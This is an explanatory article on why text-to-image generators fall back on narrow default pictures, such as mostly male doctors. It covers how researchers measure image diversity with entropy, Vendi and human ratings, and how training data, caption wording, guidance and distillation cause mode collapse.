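# Diversity and fairness in AI-generated images: why generators fall back on typical pictures, and what users can check and change

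## How a short prompt becomes a picture, and the argument about defaults

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, Google's Nano Banana models and the image tool in OpenAI's ChatGPT. The same prompt produces a different picture each time, but the pictures tend to share features that the prompt never mentioned. Researchers in computing, design and medicine who study these shared features worry mainly that the pictures leave out some groups of people and that they give designers too little to choose from.

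"A doctor" is a common test prompt. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a safety document for the image generator then newly built into GPT-4o, describes a test with short prompts for a single person, including "a doctor" and "a happy person". OpenAI ran each prompt twenty times. Across all these prompts, 79% of the people pictured were male and 67% were white, compared with 86% and 90% for the company's older generator, DALL·E 3. OpenAI gave no separate count for "a doctor", but if doctors matched the average, twenty requests would produce about sixteen men and four women. *Seeing Is Believing?*, a study of medical specialties, found a similar share with two other generators. In their pictures, 82% of the doctors were male, compared with 47% in workforce data from NHS England, which runs the English health service.

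Many of OpenAI's prompts must have favored one gender much more strongly than the average does. If each picture had a 21% chance of showing a woman, whatever the prompt, the chance of twenty men in a row would be 0.79 to the twentieth power, which is under 1%, and about 99 prompts in 100 should have produced both genders. Only 46% did. For the other 54%, all twenty pictures showed the same gender.

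These numbers date from March 2025. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) report tests of harmful content but no counts of this kind. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) put use at more than 3 billion images a week in September 2026, and its *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) put it at 4 billion two months later. OpenAI does not say how many of these images show people or start from a prompt as short as "a doctor", but one percent of the total would be 40 million a week.

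### From noise to picture

A generator samples a picture at random from the enormous range of pictures it could make for the prompt, rather than looking up a stored one. Some pictures in that range are far more probable than others. Two sampling methods are widely used.

Diffusion models, which include the Stable Diffusion family, start from noise. To train one, developers take captioned pictures, mix random noise into them (it looks like the static on an old television) and adjust a neural network until it can estimate what they mixed in. In symbols, the network receives

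x_t = a_t · x_0 + b_t · ε

where x_0 is the original picture, ε is the noise, and the weights a_t and b_t set how much of each goes into the mixture at noise level t. In the basic version, the network has to estimate ε from x_t, t and the caption. To make a new picture, the program begins with pure noise and runs the network over and over, removing a little of the estimated noise each time. The user's prompt now stands where the caption stood. After a few dozen rounds the noise has become a picture. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared four versions of Stable Diffusion and used 30 rounds. Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, used 50 to make portraits that they then blended into one typical face per prompt. A further setting, guidance, makes the model keep more closely to the prompt, at a cost in variety.

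A random number generator produces the starting noise, and a number called the seed determines its output. Some versions of the method, including the one Ding and colleagues used, add no randomness after that, so the same seed, prompt and settings produce the same picture. Gupta and Brown used the same twenty seeds for every model and occupation, which keeps chance differences in the starting noise from favouring one occupation over another. A tendency such as "80% of the doctors are men" means that, for that prompt, 80% of the possible starting noises lead to a picture of a man.

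OpenAI described its GPT-4o generator as autoregressive, a method it shares with the language models that write text. Such a model treats a picture as a long sequence of tokens, small units that each stand for a piece of the image. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and all the tokens so far, draws one at random, and repeats. The probability of a whole picture is the product of these steps:

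p(picture | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | token 1, prompt) × …

This method makes random choices at every step, while diffusion can make them only once, at the start. Early choices also constrain later ones. The Verge reported that the system works from left to right and top to bottom, so the hair in a portrait would come before the chin, and a hairstyle typical of men in the training data would make a beard more likely. The two methods can also be combined. A sample picture in OpenAI's launch post shows a whiteboard diagram running from tokens through a diffusion step to pixels, which hints at the design but falls well short of a technical description.

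The prompt must be converted to numbers before the network can use it. In Stable Diffusion XL, the model that Ding and colleagues studied, a model called CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) does this. CLIP consists of two networks, one for text and one for pictures, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Its developers trained the two together on pictures and captions from the web until a picture and its own caption got similar lists. The similarity of two lists can therefore be used to score how well a picture matches a text. A generator needs only the text network, but researchers often use both to label pictures automatically. For example, they score an image of a car against "a red car" and "a blue car" and keep the label that scores higher.

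Commercial products add more steps around the image model. ChatGPT first passes a user's request through a chat model, and Images 2.0 has a thinking mode that can search the web, reason about a basic prompt and make several images from it. The results therefore reflect the whole product, and several pictures from one request may not have been generated independently.

### What the prompt leaves open

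An attribute is a way in which pictures can differ, such as colour, age or setting, and its labels are the values it can take, such as red, blue and green for colour. A prompt specifies a few attributes and leaves the rest open. "A doctor" specifies the occupation, but not the doctor's gender, age, skin tone, clothes or expression, the room, the light, or whether the result is a photograph or a cartoon. The model has to supply a label for most of these, because a visible face, for example, must have some skin tone. A prompt is underspecified with respect to any attribute it leaves open, and whatever the model draws for that attribute is its default output.

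Each prompt therefore has a distribution for every open attribute, which gives the share of possible pictures with each label. For "a doctor", the shares for gender might be 0.8 and 0.2, while those for hair colour are spread quite differently. Five attributes with four labels each allow 1,024 combinations, so twenty pictures can show at most about 2% of them.

Many attributes that models fill in have nothing to do with people. Michelessa, Hurter and colleagues (2025), in *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation*, asked a diffusion model for "a picture of a car" and got sets of images with similar car models, colours and landscapes. Other attributes, such as attractiveness, concern people but rarely occur to the person writing the prompt. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, asked 27 generators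 for doctors, cooks, nurses and other workers without mentioning looks, and had 550 American adults rate the attractiveness of a sample of the faces from 1 to 7. Photographs of real people averaged 3.10. All 23 generators with enough rated faces to compare scored higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points.

Models from different companies can also share a default. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four models a prompt for a bride in a wedding dress beside a groom at an outdoor ceremony. The prompt didn't mention race, but all four models, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, drew a white couple. Dai and colleagues picked scenes in which one model, Qwen-Image, leaned toward a stereotype, so their examples show what a strong default looks like but give little evidence of how common such defaults are.

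Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change who appears in the pictures, even when the new words do not name the attribute that changes. In December 2025 Sati Heer-Stavert, a general practitioner at the University of Warwick, asked ChatGPT for 24 headshots of doctors in various specialties, each in a new chat so that earlier pictures could not affect later ones. According to BMJ Group's *Images do not align with medical workforce statistics*, all eight "NHS" doctors appeared to be from an ethnic minority, while the "UK" doctors appeared white. The samples are tiny and ethnicity was judged from appearance, but chance alone would very rarely produce such a clear split. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of hospital professions in six open models, found that adding a phrase such as "corporate portrait" could shift the male share from as low as 20% to as high as 80%.

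Gupta and Brown tried five phrasings for each of twenty occupations, such as "a photo of a surgeon" and "a headshot of a surgeon". The male share typically varied between phrasings by 10 to 13 percentage points (one standard deviation), depending on the model. Much of this variation may be chance, because they made only twenty pictures per phrasing. Independent samples of that size would vary by 8 to 11 points by chance alone if the true share were between 50% and 85%. They reused the same seeds, which probably removed some of this chance variation, but how much is unclear.

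A handful of pictures also gives only a rough estimate of how often a prompt produces each kind of picture. If a prompt produces two kinds equally often, each kind's share of a set of twenty will usually fall between 28% and 72%. With a hundred pictures, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%.

Naming the attribute often fixes an underspecified prompt, but it only makes that attribute more likely to appear. When Dai and colleagues asked Qwen-Image for a mover helping with a relocation, it drew a man. When they asked for "a woman mover", it still drew a man in every picture they sampled.

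### The argument in five premises

Michelessa and colleagues built a tool with which users can check and change the mix of a set of images, and the case for such tools draws partly on their reasoning. Verification, in this setting, means checking what a set of images contains, and has nothing to do with whether an image is authentic or AI-made. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Defaults are narrower than the world, and narrower than what the model can draw.
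2. Minority attributes lose the most. A minority attribute is a label that is rare in the training data or in the outputs for a given prompt, whether it is a skin tone or a colour of car.
3. This harms the people whom the pictures leave out, and it hinders people who are looking for ideas.
4. No mix that a developer fixes in advance suits every use.
5. Users who can see the mix and set it can correct it.

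The conclusion is that generators should come with tools for doing so.

Premise 1 contains two comparisons that need different evidence. Comparing a default with the world requires statistics and a decision about which population to use, such as surgeons in Britain or surgeons everywhere. Users can compare the default with what the model can draw just by trying a second prompt. If "a woman surgeon" reliably produces a good picture of a woman and "a surgeon" almost never does, the default is narrower than the model's ability, regardless of how many surgeons are women.

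Either harm in premise 3 can occur without the other. Twenty pictures of silver cars are unfair to nobody, but they are a poor start for an advertising designer. Twenty pictures of male surgeons may suit a designer who only cares about the lighting, and still give a girl who sees them a false idea of who does the job.

Premise 4 rules out a conclusion someone could draw from the first three, that OpenAI or Google should simply choose a better mix for everybody. OpenAI partly agrees with this premise. The company says its data do not indicate one correct balance of gender or race, and it treats "the founding fathers" as a prompt for which demographic variety would be a mistake. Heer-Stavert would prefer pictures of doctors to match workforce statistics, which is a fixed rule, although it gives a different mix for each country and specialty.

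Premise 5 depends on users as much as on software. Users must notice that a set of images is narrow, know which attributes to check, have reliable labels, and have an effective way to change the next set. They must also want to do this, and someone who needed one picture of a doctor and already has it may well not.

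## What a default output is and how diversity is measured

To measure how narrow a model's defaults are, researchers start with the share of each label among all the pictures the model could make from one prompt, written P(label | prompt). *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats this set of shares as the model's default and estimates it by running the same prompt many times, labelling each picture and counting the labels. If 40 of 64 cars come out grey, the estimated share of grey is 62.5%.

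A default in this sense may include varied pictures. But in *GRADE*, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) use the term "default behavior" only when at least 80% of the pictures have the same label.

*An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2026) uses "default images" in a different sense, for Midjourney pictures that closely resemble each other although their prompts have nothing in common. They tend to appear when a prompt consists of words the model has not learned, such as invented names, misspellings or words from languages that are rare in the training data. For example, the prompt "pagpag", a Tagalog word for a dish made from scavenged leftovers, can produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face. Simonen and colleagues tried 130 prompts of this kind and found ten recurring motifs in the 520 resulting pictures. They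 used the same seed throughout, which makes a resemblance more likely, but similar cases also occur in ordinary use. They also searched 757,728 Midjourney pictures, all with prompts of at most 25 characters, for groups of similar pictures with dissimilar prompts. This search found 36,243 candidate pictures, just under 5%.

Users can spot a default output by running one prompt many times, and a default image by comparing the results of many prompts. To avoid a default image, such as the woman with the cloud, the user has to find words that the model has learned, whereas the prompt "a car" already produces a car, so the user only has to vary the other details.

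### Does it, and can it?

A model that never draws a glass table unasked may still draw one on request. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) scores default and requested output separately. The Does-It score covers what a model draws for general prompts such as "A table in a living room", and the Can-It score covers what it draws when the prompt adds an attribute, as in "A metal table in a living room".

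The prompts were based on captions from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs. A language model removed or added labels to produce 930 general prompts about 30 kinds of object and 14,641 specific prompts that use 494 labels. The prompts exclude people, so the results don't cover images of doctors.

A second AI model, which can answer questions about pictures, does the scoring. For each picture it receives a question such as "Does this figure show a metal dining table?", and the probability it gives to "yes" is the picture's score for "metal". For each prompt, Teotia and colleagues then compute

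S(label) = average score of the label − average score of the attribute's other labels

The Can-It score is the average S for the label the prompt requested. The Does-It score is 1 minus the average absolute value of S over the general prompts. If no label stands out, every S is near 0 and the Does-It score is near 1.

| Model | Size (parameters) | Does-It | Can-It |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDM2.1 | 1.5 billion | 0.815 | 0.299 |
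| Flow-Int | 1.9 billion | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| LDM3.5L | 8.1 billion | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.785 | 0.326 |

LDM2.1 and LDM3.5L appear to be Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Large, and Flow-Int is a proprietary model whose training data the researchers knew. They conclude that larger models gain ability but lose variety in their defaults. Four models are a small sample for that conclusion, and the largest did not have the highest Can-It score. Changing the guidance setting within one model gives cleaner evidence of the trade-off. Raising it from 2 to 7.5 in Flow-Int raised the Can-It score from 0.261 to 0.315 and lowered the Does-It score from 0.839 to 0.802, a drop larger than the Does-It gap between the smallest and largest models.

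The Does-It scores look high partly because of how the scale works. If a model drew the same one of four labels every time and the scoring were perfect, that label would have an S of 1 and the other three would have −1/3 each. The average size of S would then be 0.5, and the Does-It score would also be 0.5. A model that always draws the same label can score 0 only when there are two labels. Pictures in which no label is recognisable also raise the score, because every S is then close to 0.

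Results for single labels are easier to interpret. From general prompts, all four models drew mostly passenger airplanes, wooden tables and perched birds. LDM3.5L could draw military airplanes, glass tables and flying birds on request, so in these cases its defaults were narrower than the range it could draw. But it struggled to draw birds with closed wings when asked, even though it drew them when the prompt did not mention wings. All four models tended to include pillows when the prompt asked for a bed "without pillows".

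The request for a woman mover that produced only men is one of many such failures. Dai and colleagues looked at scenes in which all three of Qwen-Image's pictures for a neutral prompt showed a stereotype. When they added the stereotype to the prompt, 97% of the pictures showed it. When they asked for its opposite, only 54% showed the opposite, and 31% still showed the stereotype. One successful picture is therefore weak evidence that a model can draw something reliably.

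Teotia and colleagues also compared defaults with training data, using a version of Flow-Int trained only on CC12M, a public collection of captioned web pictures. They computed the same label scores for the training pictures and the generated ones, and the scores correlated at 0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Flying birds were an exception, as they were fairly common in the training pictures but rare in the generated ones.

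### Turning pictures into labels and labels into entropy

Rassin and colleagues counted labels directly. They tested twelve models from 2024 and earlier on 100 concepts, such as cookies and suitcases. GPT-4o, a language model that can also process pictures, wrote six prompts for each concept, three with a usual setting ("a cookie in a bakery") and three with an odd one (a volcano crater). Each generator made 100 pictures per prompt. GPT-4o also wrote about four questions per concept, such as "What is the shape of the cookie?", and listed possible answers to each. It then chose an answer for every picture. Rassin and colleagues dropped a picture from the count if no listed answer fitted, often because the picture did not show the concept at all. On a sample of 1,000 pictures, GPT-4o's answers matched the majority answer of three human workers 90.2% of the time.

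They summarised the counts with entropy, a measure of how evenly the pictures are spread over the labels:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_k log₂ p_k)

Here p₁ is the share of the first label, k is the number of labels, and a label with no pictures adds nothing. H is measured in bits. Two labels with equal shares give 1 bit. An 80/20 split gives 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.72 bits, and a 98/2 split gives 0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 5.644 = 0.14 bits. By this measure, an 80/20 split is probably closer to even than most people would guess. The largest possible value of H is log₂ k, so dividing H by log₂ k gives a scaled entropy between 0 and 1.

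Scaled entropy, averaged over the 400 pairs of concept and attribute, ranged from 0.47 for FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 to 0.64 for the most varied models, including Stable Diffusion 1.4. In FLUX.1-dev's pictures, 98.3% of the cookies were round. Rassin and colleagues give the entropy of these cookie shapes as 0.03 bits, but that must be the scaled value, since a 98.3% share implies at least 0.12 bits. In 39% to 56% of the pairs, depending on the model, at least 80% of the pictures had the same label. Larger models tended to have lower entropy, which agrees with the Does-It scores. Rassin and colleagues trace much of the sameness to training captions that leave attributes out.

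The scaled figure depends on how many labels, such as cookie shapes, whoever writes the list chooses to include. An 80/20 split between two labels scores 0.72 if the list has only those two, but 0.22 if it also has eight that never appear.

Entropy also doesn't depend on which label is most common. A set with 80% men and a set with 80% women both score 0.72. Entropy can therefore stay the same when a model's default changes, for example from grey cars to red ones. Yin and colleagues found this problem when they compared image models with faster versions meant to replace them. In 67 of 1,152 comparisons, scaled entropy changed by 0.05 or less, even though at least 30% of the pictures would have needed a different colour label for the two sets to match.

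Combinations of traits can also be missing. Suppose half the people in a set of images are men and half are old. Gender and age then each have 1 bit of entropy. If all the men are old and all the women are young, only two of the four combinations appear, but you can't detect this by measuring gender and age separately.

Small samples also make entropy estimates too low on average. If a model drew eleven colours equally often, the true entropy would be 3.46 bits, but sets of twenty pictures would give about 3.04 on average, because some colours would be missing by chance. Small samples also exaggerate differences between models. Yin and colleagues simulated two models with identical defaults and 64 pictures each, and the models seemed to differ in about a fifth of their pictures. The researchers therefore subtract an estimate of this chance difference.

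### Why pooling prompts misleads

Suppose a model draws only men for "a doctor" and only women for "a nurse". A pool with equal numbers of images from both prompts is half men and half women, so its entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two labels. But the images for each prompt have zero entropy, and no user would see a female doctor unless they asked for one.

When each prompt contributes the same number of pictures, the pooled entropy equals the average entropy of the separate prompts plus a term for how much the prompts differ from each other. This term is never negative, so pooling never lowers the figure. In the example, that term accounts for the whole bit. In real data, Rassin and colleagues got an average scaled entropy of 0.57 when they pooled the six prompts for each concept and 0.44 when they kept them apart. The lower number is the relevant one for a user who types one prompt. Pooled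 figures suit other questions, such as whether a whole library of pictures shows as many women as men.

### Asking people to judge

People can compare the diversity of two sets of images, but only if they know which attribute to judge. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this with sets whose correct ranking was fixed in advance. When the instructions did not name an attribute, human experts judged 30% of the comparisons between sets of four pictures correctly, no better than guessing. When the instructions named it, the experts got 82.5% right. With sets of eight, naming the attribute gave only 53.3% accuracy, but this rose to 77.9% when the experts first had to count the different kinds in each set.

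Albuquerque and colleagues then used this counting template to compare five models on 86 concept-attribute pairs, such as apples and colour, and collected 24,591 judgments. Raters agreed closely. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 did best, and neither was significantly worse than any other model.

Counting kinds measures coverage, meaning whether each label appears at all. Seven round cookies and one square one count as two shapes, and so do four of each. Coverage may be what a designer wants from a page of ideas, but a set with seven male doctors and one female doctor would get the same count as an evenly split set. Raters can also count only the differences they can see. In one test set, the prompts specified chairs of different materials, including metal, iron and aluminium, but the raters counted only three or four kinds because several of the chairs looked much the same.

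### Measuring variety without labels

Other measures use embeddings instead of lists of labels. Embeddings are lists of numbers that CLIP and similar networks compute from pictures. By these measures, a set of pictures is varied if its embeddings are far apart.

Michelessa and colleagues used span, which is roughly the radius of the set:

span = 95th percentile of ‖z − z̄‖

where z is the embedding of a picture, z̄ is the average embedding of the set, and the bars stand for distance. Sets from their starting prompts, before users changed anything, had an average span of 0.35, and sets that users had diversified with the researchers' tool reached 0.65.

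The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, estimates how many different pictures a set effectively contains. A computer fills a table with the similarity of every pair of pictures, divides it by the number of pictures n, and finds the table's eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1 and show how the variation divides among independent directions. Then

Vendi = exp(−(λ₁ ln λ₁ + … + λₙ ln λₙ))

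The Vendi score ranges from 1, when all pictures are identical, to n, the number of pictures, when they have nothing in common. If the pictures within each group are identical and those in different groups are completely dissimilar, the nonzero eigenvalues are the groups' shares of the pictures, and the score is 2 to the power of the entropy of those shares in bits.

A set of fifty pictures of only two kinds shows how the measures differ. The table gives span as a fraction of the distance between the two kinds.

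| Split | Kinds present | Entropy (bits) | Vendi | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 80/20 | 2 | 0.72 | 1.65 | 0.80 |
| 90/10 | 2 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.90 |
| 98/2 | 2 | 0.14 | 1.10 | 0.02 |

Entropy and the Vendi score fall as the split between common and rare kinds becomes more uneven. Span rises at first because the average moves toward the common kind, leaving the rare one further out. It then drops sharply once the rare kind makes up less than 5% of the set. Span is therefore a reasonable measure of how far a set reaches, but a poor measure of fairness. The standard Vendi score also gives rare kinds little weight. *Cousins of the Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) offers adjustable versions, some more sensitive to rare items and others to duplicates.

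Real pictures don't fall into such neat groups, and which ones count as similar depends on the embedding. Albuquerque and colleagues compared the Vendi score with their raters' judgments of which of two sets was more diverse. Excluding ties, the two agreed in about 65% of cases, where guessing would give 50%, and in about 80% of the cases where the raters' counts differed by more than four. Giving the embedding network the attribute's name did not clearly improve agreement.

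A newer method ties the score to a named attribute, such as lighting or pose. *T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) uses a network trained on human judgments of how similar pictures are in that attribute. The researchers asked people what they would like to see vary in a set of four pictures, then computed the Vendi score for that attribute. Qwen-Image's ordinary output averages about 1.4 effective pictures out of four, and FLUX.2 klein, another recent model, scores nearly the same.

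They also found that image sets with more overall variety can have less variety in the attribute that users named. CADS, which adds noise to the numerical form of the prompt, gave Qwen-Image's sets more overall variety than their own method did (0.54 against 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1), but less variety in the named attribute (0.29 against 0.38). The attribute comparison favours their method because they trained it to raise that score. However, human raters also preferred its sets to those from CADS about 80% of the time, judging them more varied in the named attribute and at least as faithful to the prompt.

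### Comparing output with training pictures

None of these measures shows how much of the training data's variety a model has lost. Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, designed the Image Retrieval Score to estimate that. For each generated picture, a program finds the most similar training picture and counts how many different training pictures come up. Repeats are the informative part. If a die supposedly has a thousand faces but a thousand rolls produce only ten different results, it probably has far fewer faces. In the same way, the rate of repeats allows an estimate of how many training pictures would ever come up, however many pictures the model made. If all N training pictures were equally likely, n generated pictures would reach an expected share of

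1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ

Embeddings make even real images look less varied than they are, so the last step divides the model's score by the score for real images. For example, on a collection of heart ultrasound videos, real frames scored 86% and generated frames scored 12.3%, which gives an adjusted score of about 14%.

The best model that Dombrowski and colleagues tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, reached 77%. The models in that test take a class label, such as a breed of dog, rather than a written prompt, so the 77% does not directly describe products such as Midjourney or ChatGPT. The researchers also requested equal numbers of pictures from every class and pooled them, so variety between classes counts toward the score even if pictures of the same thing look alike. That may be why larger models did better on this test, rising from 46% for the smallest of one family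 to 75% for the largest, but had narrower defaults in the tests by Teotia and Rassin.

Dombrowski and colleagues ran a small test with written prompts on a model called DeepFloyd. They prompted it for men and for women in several jobs and used those pictures, instead of training data, as the reference. Pictures from prompts that left gender open reached only about half of the reference's diversity, roughly the score for drawing only one gender. This test compares a model's default output with what it can produce when prompted for each gender. The version based on training data compares the output with the training collection, so a model that faithfully reproduced a collection with very few female surgeons could score 100%.

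## Mode collapse and its causes

Researchers often call it mode collapse when a generator keeps drawing the same few kinds of picture. The term comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator. In a GAN, one network, the generator, turns random numbers into pictures, and a second, the discriminator, classifies pictures as real or generated. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, in practice a common kind of picture. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) defines mode collapse as a generator turning several different random inputs into the same output. According to Goodfellow, complete collapse was rare but partial collapse was common. For example, many pictures might share the same colours or show the same dog from different angles.

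*A Novel Framework for Selection of GANs for an Application* (2020) points out that the discriminator judges each picture separately, so nothing in the training rewards a varied set. A generator that can make one convincing picture of a dog can keep making it until the discriminator learns to reject it, and then switch to another.

Most diffusion models have no discriminator, but researchers still apply the term "mode collapse" to them, and more loosely than they did to GANs. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) notes the same loosening in research on language models. For image generators, the term now covers at least three different findings.

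The term "mode collapse" sometimes means that some labels are missing entirely from a generator's output. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) describes generators that miss many modes even though examples of them appear throughout the training data.

Other researchers use "mode collapse" to mean that rare labels become rarer in the output than they were in the data. *Fairness in Generative Modeling* (Zameshina, Teytaud and colleagues, 2022) uses the term this way and measures the loss by the label whose share has shrunk most. If that label falls from 5% of the data to 1% of the output, the loss is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, although only 4% of the pictures have changed.

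The term can also mean that a model produces nearly identical pictures for one prompt. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, found this in SDXL-Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell, two models built for speed. Sets of four pictures had an average Vendi score of about 2, so they were about as varied as two completely different pictures.

A model can have one of these problems without the others. It might draw yellow cars as often as they occur in its training data, but always draw the same yellow car. Similar pictures may not mean that the model has lost diversity, since all good pictures of the French flag look much alike.

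For the purpose of finding causes, a model has collapsed if its output contains fewer kinds of picture than its training data, or a much smaller share of some kinds. A model that faithfully copies skewed data, such as a collection with very few female surgeons, is biased but not collapsed. Better data would help reduce that bias, but a better sampling method would not.

Rassin and colleagues checked whether three early versions of Stable Diffusion were copying the variety in their training pictures or collapsing to less. They took captions from LAION, the public collection of web pictures used to train these models, that named a concept but not the attribute of interest, such as a cookie but not its shape, and generated new pictures from them. Scaled entropy was 0.64 for the training pictures and 0.62 for the output of versions 1.1 and 1.4. Version 2.1 was slightly more varied than its data.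 The researchers would have had to relabel 10% to 13% of the generated pictures to match the share of each attribute in the training pictures, or 17% to 18% when they used their own prompts. So these models mostly copied the variety in their training data. Newer models, such as FLUX.1-dev, have much lower entropy and may behave differently, but testing them the same way requires access to their training pictures.

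### Skewed data

A diffusion model that minimises its training error reproduces the mix of pictures that came with each caption, including any imbalance. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, measured the imbalance in a collection of 400 million captioned pictures. Of the almost 200 million people in their analysis, software labelled about 42% as men and 35% as women. About 28% appeared white, four times as many as in the next largest group, but the software could not determine race or ethnicity for more than half. The mix also depends on the caption. When captions contained crime-related words, the share of people who looked Middle Eastern was about three times as high as usual.

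Girrbach and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 for pictures of thousands of social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each category, they compared the share of women in the generated pictures with the share in training pictures whose captions used the same word. The correlation was 0.80, so a linear fit accounted for about 64% of the variation between categories.

This is good evidence that data shape the output, but it doesn't mean that 64% of the bias comes from the data. A model that doubled every imbalance would still fit a straight line perfectly, so the figure can't show whether the models copy the imbalances in the data or exaggerate them. LAION-400M also wasn't the exact training set of these models, which learned from parts of a larger collection. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired the categories with people who weren't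 white. Retraining a model on rebalanced data would be a firmer test.

### Captions that omit the ordinary

People rarely write down what they take for granted. A yellow banana is usually just "a banana" in a caption, but a green one is more likely to be "a green banana". Linguists call this reporting bias. The model learns which pictures go with each wording, so a user who types "a banana" gets images like the ones that had that short caption, which leaves out most of the green bananas.

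Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found the same pattern with gender. In LAION, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. If 20 of 100 mechanics in the data were women, about 6 of the women and 56 of the men would have captions without gender words. Women would then make up only about 10% of the pictures that match the prompt "a mechanic", half their share of the data. The captions alone would cause this drop, without any error by the model.

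Seshadri and colleagues compared training pictures for 62 occupations with pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 500 per occupation and prompt. For each occupation, they measured how much further the share of women was from 50% in the generated pictures than in the training pictures. At first the model seemed to exaggerate the imbalance by more than 12 percentage points. Most of this difference disappeared when they compared the generated pictures with training pictures whose captions resembled the prompts.

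| Training pictures used for comparison | Average exaggeration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Captions reused word for word as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure slightly understates the exaggeration, because more than half of the captions stated the person's gender and the model almost always matched it. For captions without gender words, the exaggeration was 2.05 points. It also depended on the prompt. After both adjustments, it was only 1.11 points when the prompt was "A photo of the face of" an engineer or other worker, but 8.72 points when it was "A portrait photo of" one. Caption wording therefore explains much, but not all, of the apparent collapse in this model.

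### Guidance

The evidence is more direct for guidance, because researchers can change that one setting and leave the rest of the model alone. As described earlier, a stronger setting made one model's defaults narrower. In the usual method, called classifier-free guidance, the program runs the network with the prompt and without it at each step, then exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = w × (estimate with prompt) + (1 − w) × (estimate without prompt)

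At w = 1 there is no exaggeration. Recent open models often run at settings between 3.5 and 7. In theory, the pictures should then follow the distribution

p_w(x|c) ∝ p(x|c)^w · p(x)^(1−w)

where x is a picture, c is the prompt, and ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The right-hand side equals p(x|c) multiplied by (p(x|c)/p(x))^(w−1). The ratio in brackets is how many times more likely the prompt makes a picture, so guidance favours pictures that are distinctive of the prompt.

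Suppose 80% of the pictures show men with the prompt and 60% without it. The ratio is 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 for men and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for women. With w = 3:

- men: 0.8 × 1.33² = 1.42
- women: 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05

The men's share is 1.42/(1.42 + 0.05), or about 97%. At w = 7.5, only about one picture in 2,350 would show a woman. The calculation assumes that the ratio is the same for every picture with a given label. If some pictures of women were especially typical of the prompt, guidance would make those more likely, and the share of women would fall less.

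Real samplers only approximate this distribution, as *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) also notes. They combine the two estimates separately at each noise level, which is not equivalent to sharpening the finished distribution. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, solved a simplified case exactly. In their model, pictures that fit the prompt fall into several kinds, all equally far from a central average, while pictures made without the prompt form one broad cloud around that average. Guidance exaggerates what is distinctive about each kind and concentrates the output around the picture that the model would make from a starting noise of all zeros. The researchers proved that this concentration has a limit, and found a modest degree of it in large image models.

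Their equations imply a milder loss than the formula does. For two clearly separate kinds of picture on either side of the average, with shares of 80% and 20%, guidance changes the larger share to Φ(√w · Φ⁻¹(0.8)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For w = 3 this gives 93%, compared with 98.5% from the formula. For w = 7.5 the rarer kind keeps about 1%, compared with one picture in 33,000 from the formula.

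Guidance can also make pictures of the same kind more alike. According to *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025), it suppresses the weaker kinds early in sampling and reduces the variation within each kind near the end. Using weaker guidance at the start and end of sampling and stronger guidance in the middle reduced this loss of variety.

### Faster models

Diffusion models are slow because they need dozens of steps. Developers therefore use distillation, in which a fast model (the student) learns to imitate a slow one (the teacher) in about one to four steps. A common version, distribution matching distillation, tries to minimise a quantity called the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence:

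sum over all kinds of q × ln(q/p)

Here q is the share of each kind of picture in the student's output, and p is its share in the teacher's. The sum is zero when the shares match. But the student learns only from pictures it makes itself, so if it stops making one kind, it gets no signal to bring that kind back. *Data-Forcing Distillation* (2026) explains this problem for video models.

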